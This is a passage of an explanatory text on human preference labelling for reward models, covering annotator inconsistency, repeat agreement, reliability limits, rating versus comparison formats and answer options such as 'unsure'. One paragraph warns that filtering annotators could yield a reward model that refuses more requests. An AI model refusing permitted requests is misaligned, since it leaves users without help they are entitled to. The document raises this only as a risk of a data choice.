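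The 57% is therefore the share of non-attitudes among repeats selected for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that this design cannot give a base rate. They also don't report how many identical repeats were consistent, so the total from which the 44 cases were drawn is unknown. The 25 non-attitudes would be 25% of 100 identical repeats, but 2.5% of 1,000.

The categories also depend heavily on how the researchers judged the content. They coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the output, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria conflicted and whether a stable preference was plausible. They then classified 25 cases as non-attitudes: all 18 greetings and similar exchanges, and seven of the eight factual questions. They present this link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it largely results from the coding, since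 they had decided in advance that nobody could hold a preference about a greeting. The scores hardly separate the two main categories, with average differences of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that the two can produce identical behaviour.

Another complication is that annotators rated replies within conversations, and the matching didn't cover the earlier messages. A cheerful reply to "Hello" might deserve a lower rating at the end of a long exchange than at the start, but that would hardly justify a 10 on one occasion and a 100 on another.

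The examples show that some people give very different ratings to identical outputs. This is a reason for developers to keep items like greetings out of preference datasets, as Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend. It remains unclear how common non-attitudes are on the value-laden questions that concern them most, because only four of the 44 cases had value-laden content and they classified none of those as non-attitudes.

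### Inconsistent annotators and harm ratings

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. To test it, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator:

ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's ratings

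A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they would in a random mix of prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1, so their ratings were at least somewhat consistent within themes. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

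The ratio measures how much ratings vary across different prompts, not whether they change when a prompt is repeated. A careful annotator who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones gets a higher ratio than one who gives them all 100. Ratings near 100 also have less room to vary because the scale stops there. Dividing by the annotator's own baseline removes only part of this effect. Someone who gives 100 to everything harmful and 0 to everything harmless has a large baseline and almost no variance within a harmful theme, so their ratio is close to zero. Part of the correlation may therefore come from how people use the scale.

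Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small annotation teams. They drew five annators at a time and labeled a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper reports that filtering flips 18.6% of majority labels, but the appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts, and 17 would be 18.6% of about 91. The abstract also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points. That is the difference between the two halves' averages, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points if both gave equally many ratings.

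Any filter that discards half the annotators will flip some labels on prompts near the cut-off. Isolating the effect of inconsistency would require a comparison with a randomly chosen half, which the paper doesn't report. No one trained a reward model on the filtered data either, and Ghafouri and colleagues call its effect on performance an open question. Filtering on this ratio could also do harm, because it would select annotators who judge more strictly. A model trained on their labels might refuse more requests, and the developer would have made that choice without discussing it.

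### Could noise or inattention explain it?

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a Bradley-Terry model can include parameters for careless annotators and difficult items, and that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be defensible. But they argue that these methods aren't enough because the categories need different treatment. A noise model can give every doubtful label less weight, but it can't rewrite a confusing question or reveal that a label depends on one phrase. This argument is convincing. They also claim that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to inconsistency that leans toward lower harm ratings. That claim relies on the doubtful ratio, and a model with a leniency parameter for each annotator could account for much of the lean anyway.

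Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and do well on clear items, and that it varies with content and wording. But they give no separate figures for the annotators who passed. The link with content doesn't rule out inattention either, because people are probably least attentive to items, such as greetings, that give them nothing to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for traits that would identify inconsistent annotators in advance, but demographic, political and psychological measures explained little or none of the variation. A developer would therefore have to find such annotators by repeating items.

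### The same comparisons three days later

The repeated ratings in PRISM were unplanned. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes planned repeats of comparisons, which are closer to the usual preference task than ratings are. In the main study, 87 people compared pairs of outputs for their own ChatGPT queries, where only one output in each pair drew on stored personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

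| First answer | Same output preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what someone else wanted. They still failed to repeat about a third of their choices, and about a quarter of their strong ones. Some of the 24 failures may not be reversals, because answering "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat.

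The 75 comparisons came from only ten people, so the 95% confidence interval should be wider than the roughly 57% to 77% that independent comparisons would give. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but in a sample this small it could easily be due to chance.

A simple calculation turns agreement into an estimate of label quality. Suppose that the annotator has a fixed preference on each pair, that every label matches it with the same probability a, and that errors on the two occasions are independent. The two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

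a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68, which gives a = 0.8

On these assumptions, one label in five is the reverse of what the annotator prefers. The true share is higher if annotators remember their earlier choices or make the same mistake twice, and lower if some changes were moves to "about the same" or real changes of mind. The calculation doesn't prove that a fixed preference exists, because the same 68% would appear if people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

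The calculation also gives the highest accuracy a model could reach. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% at which people repeated them. With agreement of 73.9%, a is about 0.85, so a model that had learned the fixed preference perfectly could match about 85% of the labels. That exceeds 73.9% because the repeat rate compares two noisy labels, whereas the model would add no noise of its own.

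### How unreliable labels limit other evidence

Developers often test labels by correlating them with something else, such as the number of follow-up questions passengers ask. Random error in either measure weakens that correlation. Classical test theory expresses the limit as

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels × reliability of the other measure)

where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements. For a choice between two outputs, if each output is equally likely to be the preferred one, reliability is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 68% gives 0.36. Even if the other measure had no error at all, its correlation with the labels could not exceed √0.36, or 0.6.

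| Agreement on repeats | Labels matching a fixed preference | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 68% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 82% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Suppose the count of follow-up questions has a reliability of 0.81 and the labels have a reliability of 0.36. Even a perfect relationship between them would then produce an observed correlation of only 0.54. A developer who finds 0.40 might conclude that the labels measure something else, when the correlation without random error would be about 0.74. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If response length affects both the labels and the count, the observed correlation can be too high.

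Collecting more labels per item helps when annotators share a preference. If five annotators share a preference and each label matches it 80% of the time, the majority label matches it 94% of the time. If they are guessing, the majority label is random too. Changing the question can also help. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (Alwin and Krosnick) estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that interviewed people three times, and found that it varied with features of the questions.

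### A pilot before full collection

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items during routine work, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. For high-stakes applications and datasets meant for wide use, they recommend having the same annotators repeat 20 to 30% of items after one or two weeks. A pilot can use this longer gap on a much smaller scale. The numbers and cut-offs below are suggestions for the airline project, not an established standard.

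1. Recruit 20 annotators and give each of them 30 pairs. Twenty are ordinary pairs for which the author of the definition has already decided that one output is better. Five are control pairs in which one output contains an obvious error, and five are empty pairs, such as two greetings. Use at least 100 different ordinary pairs across the team.
2. Repeat all 30 pairs one to two weeks later, with the earlier answers hidden. Swap the positions of the outputs in a random half of the repeats.
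3. Calculate agreement separately for ordinary, control and empty pairs, and for swapped and unswapped repeats. The 400 ordinary repeats give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from one person tend to resemble each other.
4. Look at the control pairs first. If agreement is below 90%, annotators are not reading carefully or do not understand the task. Fix that and run the pilot again before interpreting anything else.
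5. Stop the project if agreement on the ordinary pairs is below 60%, or no better than on the empty pairs. Narrow the definition or the range of prompts before collecting more labels.
6. Between 60 and 80%, continue with several annotators per pair. Above 80%, one label per pair may be enough for training.

The author's decision in the first step matters because people also choose inconsistently between outputs they consistently find about equal. Without it, low agreement might mean only that many pairs were close. Agreement on the empty pairs should be near 50%. If it is high when the outputs stay in place and low when they swap places, annotators are choosing by position. If it is high both ways, they are probably following some feature of the text, such as length. An "unsure" option would let annotators say they see no difference, but it would also change what counts as agreement.

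The pilot is large enough to assess the task but too small to assess individual annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable estimate, which seems optimistic. An annotator whose true agreement rate is 80% will repeat 13 or fewer of 20 choices about 9% of the time. In a team of 20 such people, one or two would score that low by chance.

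## Choosing between ratings, comparisons and rankings

In the pilot, annotators compare outputs two at a time. They could instead score each output separately or rank several at once. The same annotator may favour different outputs depending on which task she gets.

### What each format records

A rating is a score for one output, for instance from 1 to 7. Each row of the dataset contains a prompt, an output and a number. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained a reward model on such rows by regression. They rescaled each rating to a number a between 0 and 1 and minimized

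loss = (σ(r) − a)²

where r is the output's reward. Suppose the refund explanation gets a 6 and the sympathetic output a 5. If 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, the rescaled ratings are 0.83 and 0.67, and a perfect fit gives rewards of 1.61 and 0.69. Because each rating fixes a reward by itself, the zero point is no longer arbitrary, and a developer can see when both outputs are bad.

A comparison records only which output the annotator preferred, and models are usually trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. Bansal and colleagues discarded pairs that annotators called equal because this loss cannot use them.

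A ranking puts K outputs to one prompt in order. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and averaged the comparison loss over them:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(higher) − r(lower))

These pairs are not independent judgements. An annotator who puts the best of four outputs last gets three pairs wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled pairs from different prompts together, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. A ranking also cannot show an annotator's circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Six separate comparisons of four outputs can come out in 64 ways, and 40 of those contain a cycle.

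### Why the formats can disagree

All three losses assume that each output has a single reward and that every format measures it. Experiments on human choice give several reasons to doubt this.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets, such as a near-certain win of $4 and a one-in-three chance of $16. Many people chose the near-certain win but put a higher price on the other bet. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Annotators could likewise focus on different features of an output when they score it than when they compare it with another.

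Seeing options together also changes how people value them. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand dictionary. People who saw only a dictionary with 10,000 entries and an intact cover offered more than people who saw only one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Those who saw both offered more for the larger one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

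For the airline assistant, a missing refund deadline is like the number of entries, because an annotator who doesn't know the rules will notice the omission only if the other output mentions the deadline. A rude sentence is more like the torn cover, because an annotator can notice it without seeing another output. Comparisons should therefore give more weight to coverage than separate ratings do, and less to politeness. Passengers see only one output, so ratings may predict their satisfaction better, but comparisons may be better at identifying the output that helps them get their refund.

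Another problem with rankings is that the other outputs on the screen can affect how annotators compare any two of them. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave people a choice between two products and then added a decoy, a third product that was clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. The decoy increased the share of people who chose the product that was clearly better than it.

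This conflicts with the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which Sun and colleagues identify as the basis of the Bradley-Terry model. The rule makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its utility, so adding a third option cannot change the odds between the first two. Suppose 73% of annotators choose the refund explanation and 27% choose the sympathetic output. If a third output then takes 10% of the choices, those shares should fall to about 66% and 24%. If the third output is a clumsy version of the sympathetic one, and the sympathetic output's share instead rises above 27%, no fixed set of rewards can fit both the two-option and three-option results.

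Decoy experiments mostly concern consumer choices, so it is uncertain how much decoys affect people who rank AI outputs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, warns that relative judgements can depend on the set of options and can be circular. A developer who uses rankings can check whether the set affects the judgements by placing the same two outputs in several different sets.

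### Bansal and colleagues' experiment

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and comparisons agree, using models that are now several generations old. The language model Alpaca-7B wrote five outputs for each of about 5,200 instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled them in both formats. In the human part of the study, which used 500 pairs, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either rated the 1,000 outputs from 1 to 7 or compared the two outputs in each pair, with "equal" allowed. Four workers judged each item.

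The researchers combined three workers' answers in each format and converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which output had the higher score. The table gives the share of the 500 pairs in each combination. (The paper calls comparisons "rankings".)

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: output 1 | Comparison: output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Output 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
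| Output 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the formats chose opposite outputs. Bansal and colleagues conclude that about 60% of the data can yield contradictory preferences, but most of these cases involve a tie in one format rather than opposite choices.

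Agreement between the two formats is still poor. Both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners were opposite in about 34% of those, compared with 50% for guessing. Independent answers with the same overall share of each answer would match 33% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) is about 0.11.

The format did not necessarily cause the disagreement, because different people did the two tasks. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as one in which the same annotators gave both kinds of label, but according to the study's appendix, 26 workers took part, 13 for each format.

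Disagreement between people could explain much of the result. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often a fourth worker's comparison matched the verdict of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". The score was 62.7%, and scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%. Independent answers would score 56%. So changing both the format and the people produced about as much disagreement as changing the person alone. The 62.7% is only a rough benchmark, because the table compares two verdicts from three people each, which should be more stable than one person's answer. The format may have had some effect, but these data cannot show how large it was.

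In another test, annotators saw both outputs together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Hsee's effect could explain this, but so could noise, and the paper doesn't report how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first.

The workers' explanations are also inconclusive. In one example, workers who compared the outputs preferred the denser one, while workers who rated them marked it down for being dense and ignoring the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with density helping in ratings and accuracy mattering more in comparisons.

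A better design would have the same annotators do both tasks and repeat each one. If the correlation between the formats were clearly below the limit set by their reliabilities, that would be evidence of a format effect.

### Training and testing in the same format

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 outputs for each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers selected the output that each reward model scored highest. People then judged the selected outputs against those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

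| Reward model trained on | People compared outputs | People rated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |

The paper concludes that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. The first column supports this, but the 0.7-point difference in the second is about four of the 553 instructions. The model trained on comparisons also had nearly twice as many labels (46,500 against 24,600), so it may have been the better model, with separate ratings too coarse to show it. A developer should still test in both formats, because an improvement that appears in only one may not matter much to users.

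### Newer judges

Studies of more recent AI judges also find that separate scores and direct comparisons give different results, largely because separate scores tie so often. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both ways. Separate scores from 0 to 100 tied on 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available scores.

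GPT-5 could often identify the better of two outputs that it had scored equally. On 3,662 such pairs where the reference labels had a winner, its comparisons named a winner 97.9% of the time and were right in 78.5% of cases. Comparisons did not always help as much in stricter tests with four outputs to choose from. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly found that AI judges' scores clustered near the top of the scale, and that when a judge scored the same output repeatedly, at least one score in five differed from its most common score.

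*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the same strict definition of inconsistency as Bansal and colleagues, counting a tie in only one format as a failure. The language model Llama-3.1-70B was inconsistent on 23.3% of pairs, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the 2023 study. This difference doesn't show that judges have improved, because *TrustJudge* balanced its pairs across score levels, which probably left fewer close ones. None of these results shows how often people would contradict themselves when judging the outputs of current models.

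### Comparisons need no shared scale

A rating depends on the quality of the output, but also on how lenient the annotator is and how far her standards have drifted during the day. If two annotators rate one output each, the difference between their ratings includes the difference in their leniency. When one annotator compares both outputs, her leniency applies equally to each and cancels out, as does most of any drift in her standards.

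Zhao and colleagues measured this by having the same people use both formats, although they judged paintings. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, rated 150 works from 1 to 5 on five qualities and also compared pairs of them. Individual specialists' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, even though they had all studied reference paintings for each level.

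Experts agreed more closely on rankings built from their comparisons than on rankings built from their ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparisons took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took only 7. The experts also rated the paintings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgements. When they converted the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs, the difference was fairly small, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings.

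*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites similar evidence from text, in studies where comparing essays made teachers' assessments more consistent and accurate. However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that putting outputs side by side can magnify unimportant differences in tone or style. An annotator who has to pick one of two equally correct refund explanations may choose the one with nicer headings, and the dataset will record that choice in the same way as a preference for an answer that corrects a serious error.

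### Comparisons don't show how much a difference matters

Ordinal data record which output is better, while cardinal data also record by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm trained only on ordinal comparisons can always find the model that the developer would prefer.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better output for the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better output for the second. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about the first prompt and wants model 1, while the other cares more about the second and wants model 2. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the model they didn't want.

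The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the reward gap between two outputs from how often people choose each one. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this frequency can fail to reflect how much the difference matters. In their example, people would almost always prefer the version of an output without a spelling mistake, and almost always prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The model would assign similar gaps to both pairs, though the difference in medical advice matters far more.

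Their alternative is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one output with the other. The reward model then minimizes

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

where w is the stated amount, divided by the standard deviation of that annotator's amounts. Five annotators gave such amounts for over 25,000 pairs and said that each pair took 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

To test the method, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, while training on plain comparisons did so in 83.3%. The two methods chose differently in only 48 cases. In a full training run, they produced the preferred output about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Training on the amounts did better when the researchers weighted the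 pairs by stated amount, but worse on differences in style.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that ordinal data can fail, not how often. Stated amounts have weaknesses too, since nobody actually paid and dividing by the standard deviation assumes that a typical difference matters equally to every annotator. Ordinary ratings don't solve the problem either, because the step from 1 to 2 on a seven-point scale may not be worth the same as the step from 6 to 7. Whitfill and Slocum's labels still come from comparing two outputs, so a developer can keep comparisons and add a measure of preference strength, as the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset does with graded answers.

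### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs affects label quality as much as the annotators do. Sun and colleagues model the chance that an annotator picks the better output as σ(β × reward gap), where β is the annotator's skill. If the rewards of outputs to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the share of correct labels depends only on β × s. The share is 67.5% when β × s is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. Doubling the spread in quality, for instance by drawing outputs from different models, therefore raises the share as much as doubling the annotators' skill.

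Yet Sun and colleagues also derive a reason to compare outputs with similar rewards. When one output nearly always wins, a small error in its estimated probability of winning produces a large error in the estimated reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better output wins.

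| True reward gap | Labels that pick the better output | Information about the gap, relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no better output | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 42% |
| 4 | 98% | 7% |

The two recommendations serve different aims. Pairs far apart give reliable evidence about the order of the outputs, while close pairs give more evidence about the size of the gap. But annotators are most likely to have no preference when the pair is close, and the formula assumes that they have one. Gaps of about 1 to 2 look like a sensible compromise.

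The mix of pairs also affects how reliable a judge appears. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested AI judges on school texts that teachers had compared for readability. When the two texts swapped positions, the judges contradicted themselves mainly on pairs that were close in readability, though every judge also did so on some pairs that were far apart. A consistency figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports how close the pairs were.

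Annotators can also compare outputs to different prompts. For example, an annotator might decide whether the refund explanation answers its question better than another output answers a question about a delay. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions, outputs to different prompts differ more in reward on average than outputs to the same prompt, so annotators label more of the pairs correctly. The proof assumes that annotators are as skilled at these comparisons as at ordinary ones, which seems doubtful because they must judge how well each output answers a different question.

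The extra accuracy may also be of limited use to a developer choosing among outputs for the same prompt, because it comes from differences between prompts. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in reference scores was between prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts, and using them to choose among four outputs achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. Cross-prompt comparisons are more useful for finding the kinds of question that an assistant handles badly, because without them the reward scale has an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

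### Matching the format to the construct

| What the developer wants to measure | Suitable format | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an output meets a minimum standard, such as giving no dangerous advice | Separate ratings, with a description of each level | Annotators use the scale differently |
| Which of two outputs better meets a rubric | Comparison | Both outputs may be bad |
| Small differences in tone or literary quality | Comparison | Trivial differences look important |
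| A user's satisfaction with the one output they see | Rating by that user | The user doesn't notice what is missing |
| The order of several short outputs | Ranking | Other outputs in the set affect the order |
| How much one improvement matters compared with another | Comparison with a measure of strength | Stated strength may not match real importance |

Developers can also combine formats. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a search product whose expert annotators give both detailed scores and an overall comparison. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, then fixed the scale with paintings that the experts had rated alike. Scores from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with these fixed points, and by 0.28 without them.

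The definition of helpfulness for the airline assistant specifies when one output is more helpful than another, so comparisons are the natural format. But comparisons can't show whether the preferred output is good enough to send to a passenger. To check this, annotators could also rate a sample of the preferred outputs against a written minimum standard.

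## Choosing which answers to offer

After choosing comparisons, the developer of the airline task must decide which answers annotators may give. Published projects have made very different decisions. Christiano and colleagues let contractors decline to compare two clips. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports judgements of summaries, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection of HH-RLHF. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the labels behind Meta's model, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a voting site, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents NVIDIA's open dataset. Two projects from 2026 compare recordings of actions instead of text. *CoArena* (Kovuru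 and Jannu) proposes a public arena for AI agents that operate a computer, and *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues) trains simulated robots.

| Project | Answers on offer | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Left, right, equally good, can't compare | "Equally good" counts half for each clip; "can't compare" drops the pair |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | A nine-point scale of confidence that one summary is better | Training uses the preferred summary |
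| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | One of two outputs: the more helpful, or in red-teaming the more harmful | Each released row has a chosen and a rejected output |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | One of two outputs, which is "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" | Every answer yields a chosen and a rejected output; a separate label records safety |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | A, B, tie, both are bad | The site's published ranking code counts "both are bad" as a tie |
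| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Six grades from "A much better" to "B much better", or "neither response is valid" | One "neither" removes the pair |
| Kovuru and Jannu, 2026 | One side, tie, both unacceptable, abstain | The paper describes a design and reports no real votes |
| Taranovic and colleagues, 2026 | One of two robot videos, no tie | Every answer becomes a training pair |

Datasets can record the same opinion in different ways. Suppose an annotator finds both outputs for an airline prompt useless. If the task offers only A and B, as in the robot study, the annotator has to pick one, and the dataset records an ordinary preference. A visitor to Chatbot Arena would click "both are bad", which the ranking code treats as a draw. HelpSteer3-Preference would leave the pair out.

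Developers who download a dataset need to know which options annotators had in order to interpret its scores. HelpSteer3-Preference contains scores of 0, meaning that the two outputs are equal overall, although no annotator could give that answer. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores for each pair that agree best, drop the pair if those scores differ by more than 2 points, and round the average. The annotators' scale runs from −3 to 3 without a 0, so scores that favor different outputs can pass this filter only if they are +1 and −1. Every 0 therefore comes from three annotators who each found one output slightly better but split two to one over which.

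### What people infer from the options

Survey researchers have tested the effect of answer options by giving randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, Schuman and Presser (1981) asked Americans what children most need to learn to prepare for life. "To think for themselves" was chosen by 61.5% of people when it was on a list, but 4.6% gave an answer in that category when they had to come up with their own.

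Neither figure is clearly right. The list may have reminded people of something they care about, or it may have offered an attractive phrase to people who would otherwise have named something more concrete. The open question has its own bias, because people leave out what they take for granted.

People tend to choose from the listed answers even when they are invited to give a different one. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Scott asked about the most important problem facing the United States. Only 2.4% of people who answered in their own words named energy shortages, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Other people heard these four as a list and could name a different problem, but 60% chose one of the four.

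A comment box is therefore a poor substitute for a missing answer option. If annotators on the airline project can only click A or B, few of them will comment that neither output should go to a passenger, and the developer may take the lack of comments as approval.

People also treat the options as information about what is normal. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked German adults how much television they watched per day. One version offered answers from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". On the first scale, 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the second. The usual explanation is that people don't remember exactly how much they watch, assume that the middle of the scale describes an average person, and place themselves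 relative to it.

The options in a preference task give annotators similar hints. Offering six grades of "better" suggests that one output usually wins, while a "both are bad" button suggests that failures are common. This reasoning is extrapolated from surveys about habits and opinions, and annotators have less need to guess because they can see the outputs. The effect is probably weakest when one output contains an obvious error and strongest on close pairs, where annotators have little else to base their choice on.

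### "Unsure"

The argument for an "unsure" option is that people who can't answer will otherwise make something up. Schuman and Presser asked people about a farm-trade bill that almost nobody had heard of. Roughly three in ten gave an opinion when the question didn't mention having no opinion, compared with about one in ten when it did. An annotator who doesn't know the refund rules is in a similar position, and her guess would look like any other label.

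*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) used nine experiments in three household surveys to test whether "no opinion" options attract only people without opinions. If so, removing the option should add random answers to the data. But answers were as consistent over time without the option as with it, and they shifted just as much when the question's content changed. The option was most popular among people with less education, among people who put little effort into answering, and on questions late in the interview. Krosnick and colleagues conclude that it mostly encourages people to satisfice, that is, to stop thinking about the question.

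The survey result may not carry over fully to annotation. Most adults can form some view on a public issue if they try, but an annotator who doesn't know an airline's refund deadline can't find it by thinking harder. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per pair also have a stronger reason than survey respondents to click whatever ends the task soonest.

Suppose that 60% of annotators know the refund rules and choose output A 73% of the time, while the other 40% know nothing about them. If everyone has to choose and the second group guesses, A gets 63.8% of the labels, and the learned reward gap falls from 1 to 0.57. If the second group presses an "unsure" button instead of guessing, the gap returns to 1. But if, without the button, that group would have read both outputs and judged as well as the others, the gap is 1 either way, and the developer loses two-fifths of the labels by adding the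 button. In practice, the lost labels would tend to come from long or difficult pairs, where labels are most useful.

Developers can use the pilot described earlier, in which half of the annotators could see an "unsure" button and half could not, to find out which case they are in. If the button removes guesses, the remaining answers from the group that could see it should be more consistent across repeated pairs than the other group's answers. With 400 repeated pairs in each group, the difference in agreement would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the test would detect only a fairly large effect.

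The word "unsure" also covers several states. An annotator may see no difference in quality, may lack the knowledge to judge, or may not understand the prompt. The first is evidence that the reward gap is small, but the other two provide no information about the outputs. Christiano and colleagues separated the first from the other two by offering both "equally good" and a way to decline, and Kovuru and Jannu also separate ties from abstentions. *Llama 2* combined them in "negligibly better / unsure", so that label doesn't show whether the outputs were close or the annotator couldn't judge them.

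The option "I can't judge this pair", followed by a short list of reasons, is better than a bare "unsure". Annotators who choose it are stating a fact about themselves, and they are less tempted to use it as a shortcut because they have to give a reason. The developer can also use the reasons to decide whether to hire people with different knowledge or rewrite the prompt.

### "Both bad" and "neither valid"

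"Both are bad" is a judgment of absolute quality, which the Bradley-Terry loss cannot use, so most projects discard the answer or convert it into something else. In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judge each pair, and a single answer of "neither response is valid" removes it. If, hypothetically, each annotator independently had a 5% chance of giving that answer, the rule would remove 14% of pairs with three annotators and 23% of pairs with five. The removed pairs would come mainly from prompts that both models handled badly. A reward model trained on the rest gets few examples of outright failure, although reinforcement learning on hard prompts will produce many.

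Removing comparisons marked "neither" is reasonable if the label means that both outputs are in the wrong language or break off partway. It is harder to justify if annotators use the label for outputs that are merely disappointing. "Invalid", "unacceptable" and "bad" set different standards, and the standard for "bad" probably rises as people get used to better models. Votes of "both are bad" collected over two years would then reflect changes in both the models and the voters.

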